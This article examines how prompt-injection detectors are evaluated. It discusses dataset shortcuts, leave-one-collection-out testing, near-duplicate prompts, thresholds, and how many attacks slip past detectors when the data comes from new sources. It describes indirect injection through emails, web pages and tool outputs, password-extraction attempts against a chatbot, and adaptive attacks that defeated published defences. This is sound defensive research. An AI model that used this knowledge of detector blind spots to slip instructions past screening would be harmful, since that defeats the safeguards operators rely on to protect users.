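A detector of malicious prompts can recognise the collection a prompt came from, much as a driving model can recognise a street it trained on. These detectors are small models that companies put in front of a chatbot or an AI agent. They score how likely each piece of incoming text is to make the main model misbehave, and text that scores above a threshold is blocked. The text may come from the user, or from an email, web page or program output that an agent reads. Security researchers call malicious instructions in such outside material indirect prompt injection.

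Developers typically train and test detectors on pooled public collections of prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Merging two closely related collections left 17, of which six were wholly malicious, five wholly harmless and six mixed.

When every prompt in a collection is malicious, any feature that identifies the collection also predicts the label. Mosscap, one of Fomin's collections, consists of roughly 10,000 attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and the same standing instruction precedes each one. A detector could label them all correctly by recognising that instruction, but it would then also flag a harmless question that followed it. Splitting the pooled prompts at random puts prompts from every collection in both the training and test data, so the shortcut works in the test too.

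Medical researchers ran into this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Several teams trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays, but took the X-rays of patients with the disease from different hospitals than those of patients without it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, showed that such models did well on new X-rays from the same sources and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The models relied partly on features unrelated to the lungs, such as text markers near the edge of the image.

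### Leaving out one collection at a time

Fomin's detector is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model while the model processes a prompt. Fomin first tested it with ordinary cross-validation, which means shuffling all the prompts, dividing them into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, then rotating until each part has been the test data once. The stricter test, leave-one-dataset-out, works like this:

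1. Set one whole collection aside.
2. Train a new detector on all the other collections.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the collection that was set aside.
4. Put that collection back, set the next one aside and train again.
5. When every collection has had its turn, report the results for each one and for all the scores together.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the same ranking measure as for the sepsis alarms.

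| Language model behind the detector | Ordinary cross-validation | One collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores in the last row differ by 16.9. The four detectors look equally good under ordinary cross-validation, so a developer who relied on it might choose the smallest model to save money and end up with the one that performs worst on new sources.

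The results for single collections vary even more. The Llama detector's accuracy on Mosscap fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when Fomin left that collection out of training, while its accuracy on another collection, SafeGuard, fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent collection without having trained on it, and the smallest Qwen detector caught none.

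Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and could benefit from doubts about other detectors. But the code and the collections are public, and the paper includes a comparison in which Fomin's own detector mostly does worse. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, Fomin's detector caught 20.5% of indirect injections from left-out collections, compared with 37.3% for Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

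### How much of the gap comes from recognising the source

Fomin trained a separate classifier to guess which of the 18 collections a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using a processed version of the language model's internal numbers, and 89.1% of the time using the raw numbers, which the main detector uses. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

This proves that the detector could use the shortcut, but not that it does. When Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular collections, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

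Seven attempted repairs also failed to close the gap. They included training the detector to ignore the source, giving small collections more weight and balancing the classes, and they changed the leave-one-dataset-out result by between -1.75 and +0.7 points. The 1.75-point loss came from deleting the 16 directions in the data that best identified the source. This improved detection by 21.4 points on one collection of malicious emails but reduced it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The overall loss probably occurred because some of the information that identifies a source also identifies an attack. For example, if most injections inside program output come from one collection, an instruction inside program output is a sign of both that collection and an attack.

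Other causes probably contribute to the gap, since it also appears in mixed collections, where the source alone doesn't determine the label. It averaged 12.5 points in five of them, perhaps because the attacks in each collection share a distinctive style. Leaving out a collection can also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack.

The pooled AUC may also exaggerate the gap a little. Leaving out each collection in turn produces 17 separately trained detectors, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the collections. Pooling the scores nevertheless compares malicious prompts scored by one detector with harmless prompts scored by another.

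### Near-duplicate prompts and withheld types of attack

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) offers a way to tell some of these causes apart. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts in 16 categories from a limited stock of templates and short documents, then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model that many detectors build on. The detector scored 100% on a random 10% of the training prompts held back as a test, but 70.1% of those held-back prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

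The second test used new documents and new wording, and included three types of attack that Akhi had withheld from training. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% that a detector would score by labelling every prompt malicious. On average, the detector missed 278 of the 811 attacks and raised false alarms on 24 of the 418 harmless prompts.

The shared openings don't explain the missed attacks. When Akhi repeated the experiment with new wording, the detector caught all 323 attacks of the types it had trained on, and every attack it missed belonged to a withheld type. The detector did worse on harmless prompts with new wording, clearing only 78.5% of documents that contained ordinary instructions for a human reader.

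Akhi then added 24 examples of the two largest withheld types to the training data. Accuracy on a test containing the remaining attacks of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Changing the size of the model or the amount of other training data had no consistent effect. But the added examples were all malicious, so the detector learned to treat their unusual form as a sign of an attack. The share of harmless prompts in one such form that it correctly cleared fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. Adding harmless prompts in the same form would probably have prevented this, but Akhi leaves that for future work.

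Near-duplicates are still worth controlling, and searching for identical texts won't find them. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, 2026) made sure that no text appeared in both their training and test data, but that check can't detect two different prompts made from the same template. Goehausen and Sousa (*Gate AI*, 2026) cut each text into overlapping five-character pieces. They grouped two texts if their shared pieces made up at least about 80% of all the pieces in the pair, then kept each group on one side of the split.

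Goehausen and Sousa use this stricter split only as a check on their company's own detector. Their main result comes from a random split, where the detector's F1 score was between 98.5% and 98.7% in each of the five parts. About 73% of their test prompts are malicious, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 84.4%.

A test can be too easy even without attacks copied from the detector's training data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) examined PIGuard, a detector released in 2025 whose published training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with and without inserted attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 97.9% of BIPIA's attacks, and 95.1% when Liu kept only attacks whose text did not appear in the training data. The remaining attacks came from the same generator as the copies and appeared in the same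 kinds of documents, so removing the copies hardly made the test harder.

### How many attacks get through

A gap in AUC is hard to interpret as a risk. An operator needs to know how many attacks get through at a false-alarm rate that users will tolerate. That rate has to be low because most text is harmless. At 1%, a company that screens a million harmless messages a day wrongly blocks 10,000 of them. False alarms disrupt agents more, because one blocked program output can stop a whole task. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in one of Liu's tests, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

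To convert Fomin's two AUC figures, suppose that the scores of harmless and malicious prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

share of attacks caught at 1% false alarms = Φ(d − 2.326)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre, and only 1% of harmless prompts score more than 2.326 standard deviations above theirs. An AUC of 0.996 gives d = 3.751, so the detector catches Φ(1.425), or about 92% of attacks. An AUC of 0.912 gives d = 1.914 and Φ(−0.412), or about 34%. Out of 10,000 attacks, about 770 get through according to ordinary cross-validation and about 6,600 when the source is new. A gap of 8.4 points in AUC thus corresponds to more than eight times as many successful attacks.

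Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but the formula roughly matches what Fomin measured on left-out collections. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it predicts that the detector catches 23% of attacks, and the measured rates were 11.5% to 45.8%, depending on the type of attack. At 3%, it predicts 51%, somewhat below the measured range of 54% to 88%.

Two other studies directly measured detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a DeBERTa detector on three collections and tested it on those and on others. Liu tested 15 released detectors on BIPIA and on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle tasks such as email and banking.

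| Detector | Test data | Attacks caught | Attacks that get through per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Same collections as training | 74.4% | 2,560 |
| DeBERTa | New collections, mainly harmful requests | 33.7% | 6,630 |
| DeBERTa | New collection, prompt injection | 9.8% | 9,020 |
| PIGuard | BIPIA, similar to its training data | 95.1% | 490 |
| PIGuard | Tool outputs in AgentDojo | 2.1% | 9,790 |
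| Horizon-Labs | BIPIA | 37.7% | 6,230 |
| Horizon-Labs | Tool outputs in AgentDojo | 82.2% | 1,780 |

The first row is the least certain because its test has only 40 harmless prompts, so each false alarm adds 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. The PIGuard figures come from tests with more than 400 attacks and more than 500 harmless texts each, and the difference between the figures is far too large to be due to chance.

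Horizon-Labs did well on AgentDojo, although Liu found no AgentDojo attack text in the training sources that could be checked. Those sources do include attacks placed in documents and program outputs, so training on the form of an attack seems to matter more than training on its exact words. PIGuard's results support this explanation. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in another simulated environment, but only as short standalone prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those whose text it had trained on and 55.8% of the others.

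A good result on one test is a poor reason to choose a detector for another job. Of 15 detectors, PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### Thresholds and confident mistakes

Liu set each threshold using the harmless texts in the test itself. This favours the detectors, because a company has to choose its threshold before it sees the traffic. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) chose thresholds more realistically, setting them so that each of three released detectors flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then keeping them for other data. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the data.

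The detectors were also confident when they were wrong, giving the attacks they missed an average probability of 1% or less of being malicious. Missed attacks score below the detection threshold by definition, so a very low threshold could explain part of this. The low scores still matter if a company sends only doubtful prompts to a larger model or a person for review. Majhi and colleagues tested small classifiers for such a system on five collections kept out of training. The classifiers confidently called 72% of the attacks harmless, so those attacks never reached the larger model.

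A standard check of whether scores can be trusted as probabilities may not reveal this. It compares the predicted probability of an attack with the actual share of attacks, averaged over all the texts. One of Biswas's detectors had an average error of 0.06 on a test with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, but an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up 7% of the texts, so an error that large adds only about 0.065 to the average. It would add even less in real traffic, where attacks are rarer.

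### When leaving out a source is too harsh, and when it is too mild

Leaving a collection out of the training data can cause errors that a detector wouldn't make in use. When Fomin left out the Enron collection, which consists of harmless office emails, the detector wrongly flagged 17.4% of them. When the training data included Enron emails, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other Enron emails. Fomin's pool also contains about 10,000 malicious emails from another collection, so without Enron most of the emails left in the training data were probably attacks. A company that screens office email would train its detector on harmless email, and a split should imitate deployment, so 17.4% is too high an estimate for that company. The 0.8% is probably too low, since the company's staff don't write like Enron's did some 25 years ago.

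Collections also differ in what they label malicious. Some contain plain requests for harmful information, and others contain attempts to override a model's instructions. In Fomin's comparison, ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector caught none of the harmful requests, which it was never meant to catch. Much of Majhi and colleagues' training data consisted of attempts to get around a chatbot's rules, but their new collections included AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist mostly of harmful requests. Some of the detectors' failures on new sources therefore reflect differences in labelling, and a developer should settle on one definition of "malicious" before pooling data.

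Leaving out one collection at a time can be too easy a test when collections resemble one another. If AdvBench is left out, the detector still trains on similar requests in HarmBench. Fomin's detector caught 71.1% of the attacks in these two collections when each was left out separately, but 44.6% when both were left out together. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another collection. These prompts were all harmless, so the copies make it easier to avoid false alarms on a left-out collection.

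These tests are easier on a detector than a determined attacker would be. Their attacks are all fixed texts written without reference to the detector under test, whereas a real attacker can try again after a failure and keep whatever works. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that got past twelve recent defences by adapting the attacks to each one. Liu therefore treats the measured detection rates as upper limits. The figure of 6,600 in 10,000 is an estimate for existing attacks from a new source. To learn how a detector holds up against attackers who adapt, a developer needs a separate test in which skilled people try to defeat it.

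### Security standards and test data

European and American bodies have begun to cover such attacks. ETSI's European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), applies to generative AI but isn't meant for systems that academics build purely for research. It addresses risks including indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. In the United States, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks and countermeasures for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report supplies common terms for later standards and practice guides, so a buyer can use it to describe which attacks a test covered, but not to decide whether a system passed.

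The medical-device principles from IMDRF are a more useful model for the split itself because, under them, developers should account for shared sites and collection methods when separating training data from test data. For prompts, this would mean putting each collection, and everything made from the same templates, entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

A buyer can check whether a detector was tested on the sources it learned from only if the supplier reveals what it trained on. Of the 15 detectors Liu tested, only two came with enough published information for an audit. Without that information, a company can still test a detector on attacks written after the detector's release, which can't have been in its training data. False alarms are easier to check, because the company can run the detector on its own harmless traffic and count how many tasks the detector would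 have stopped.
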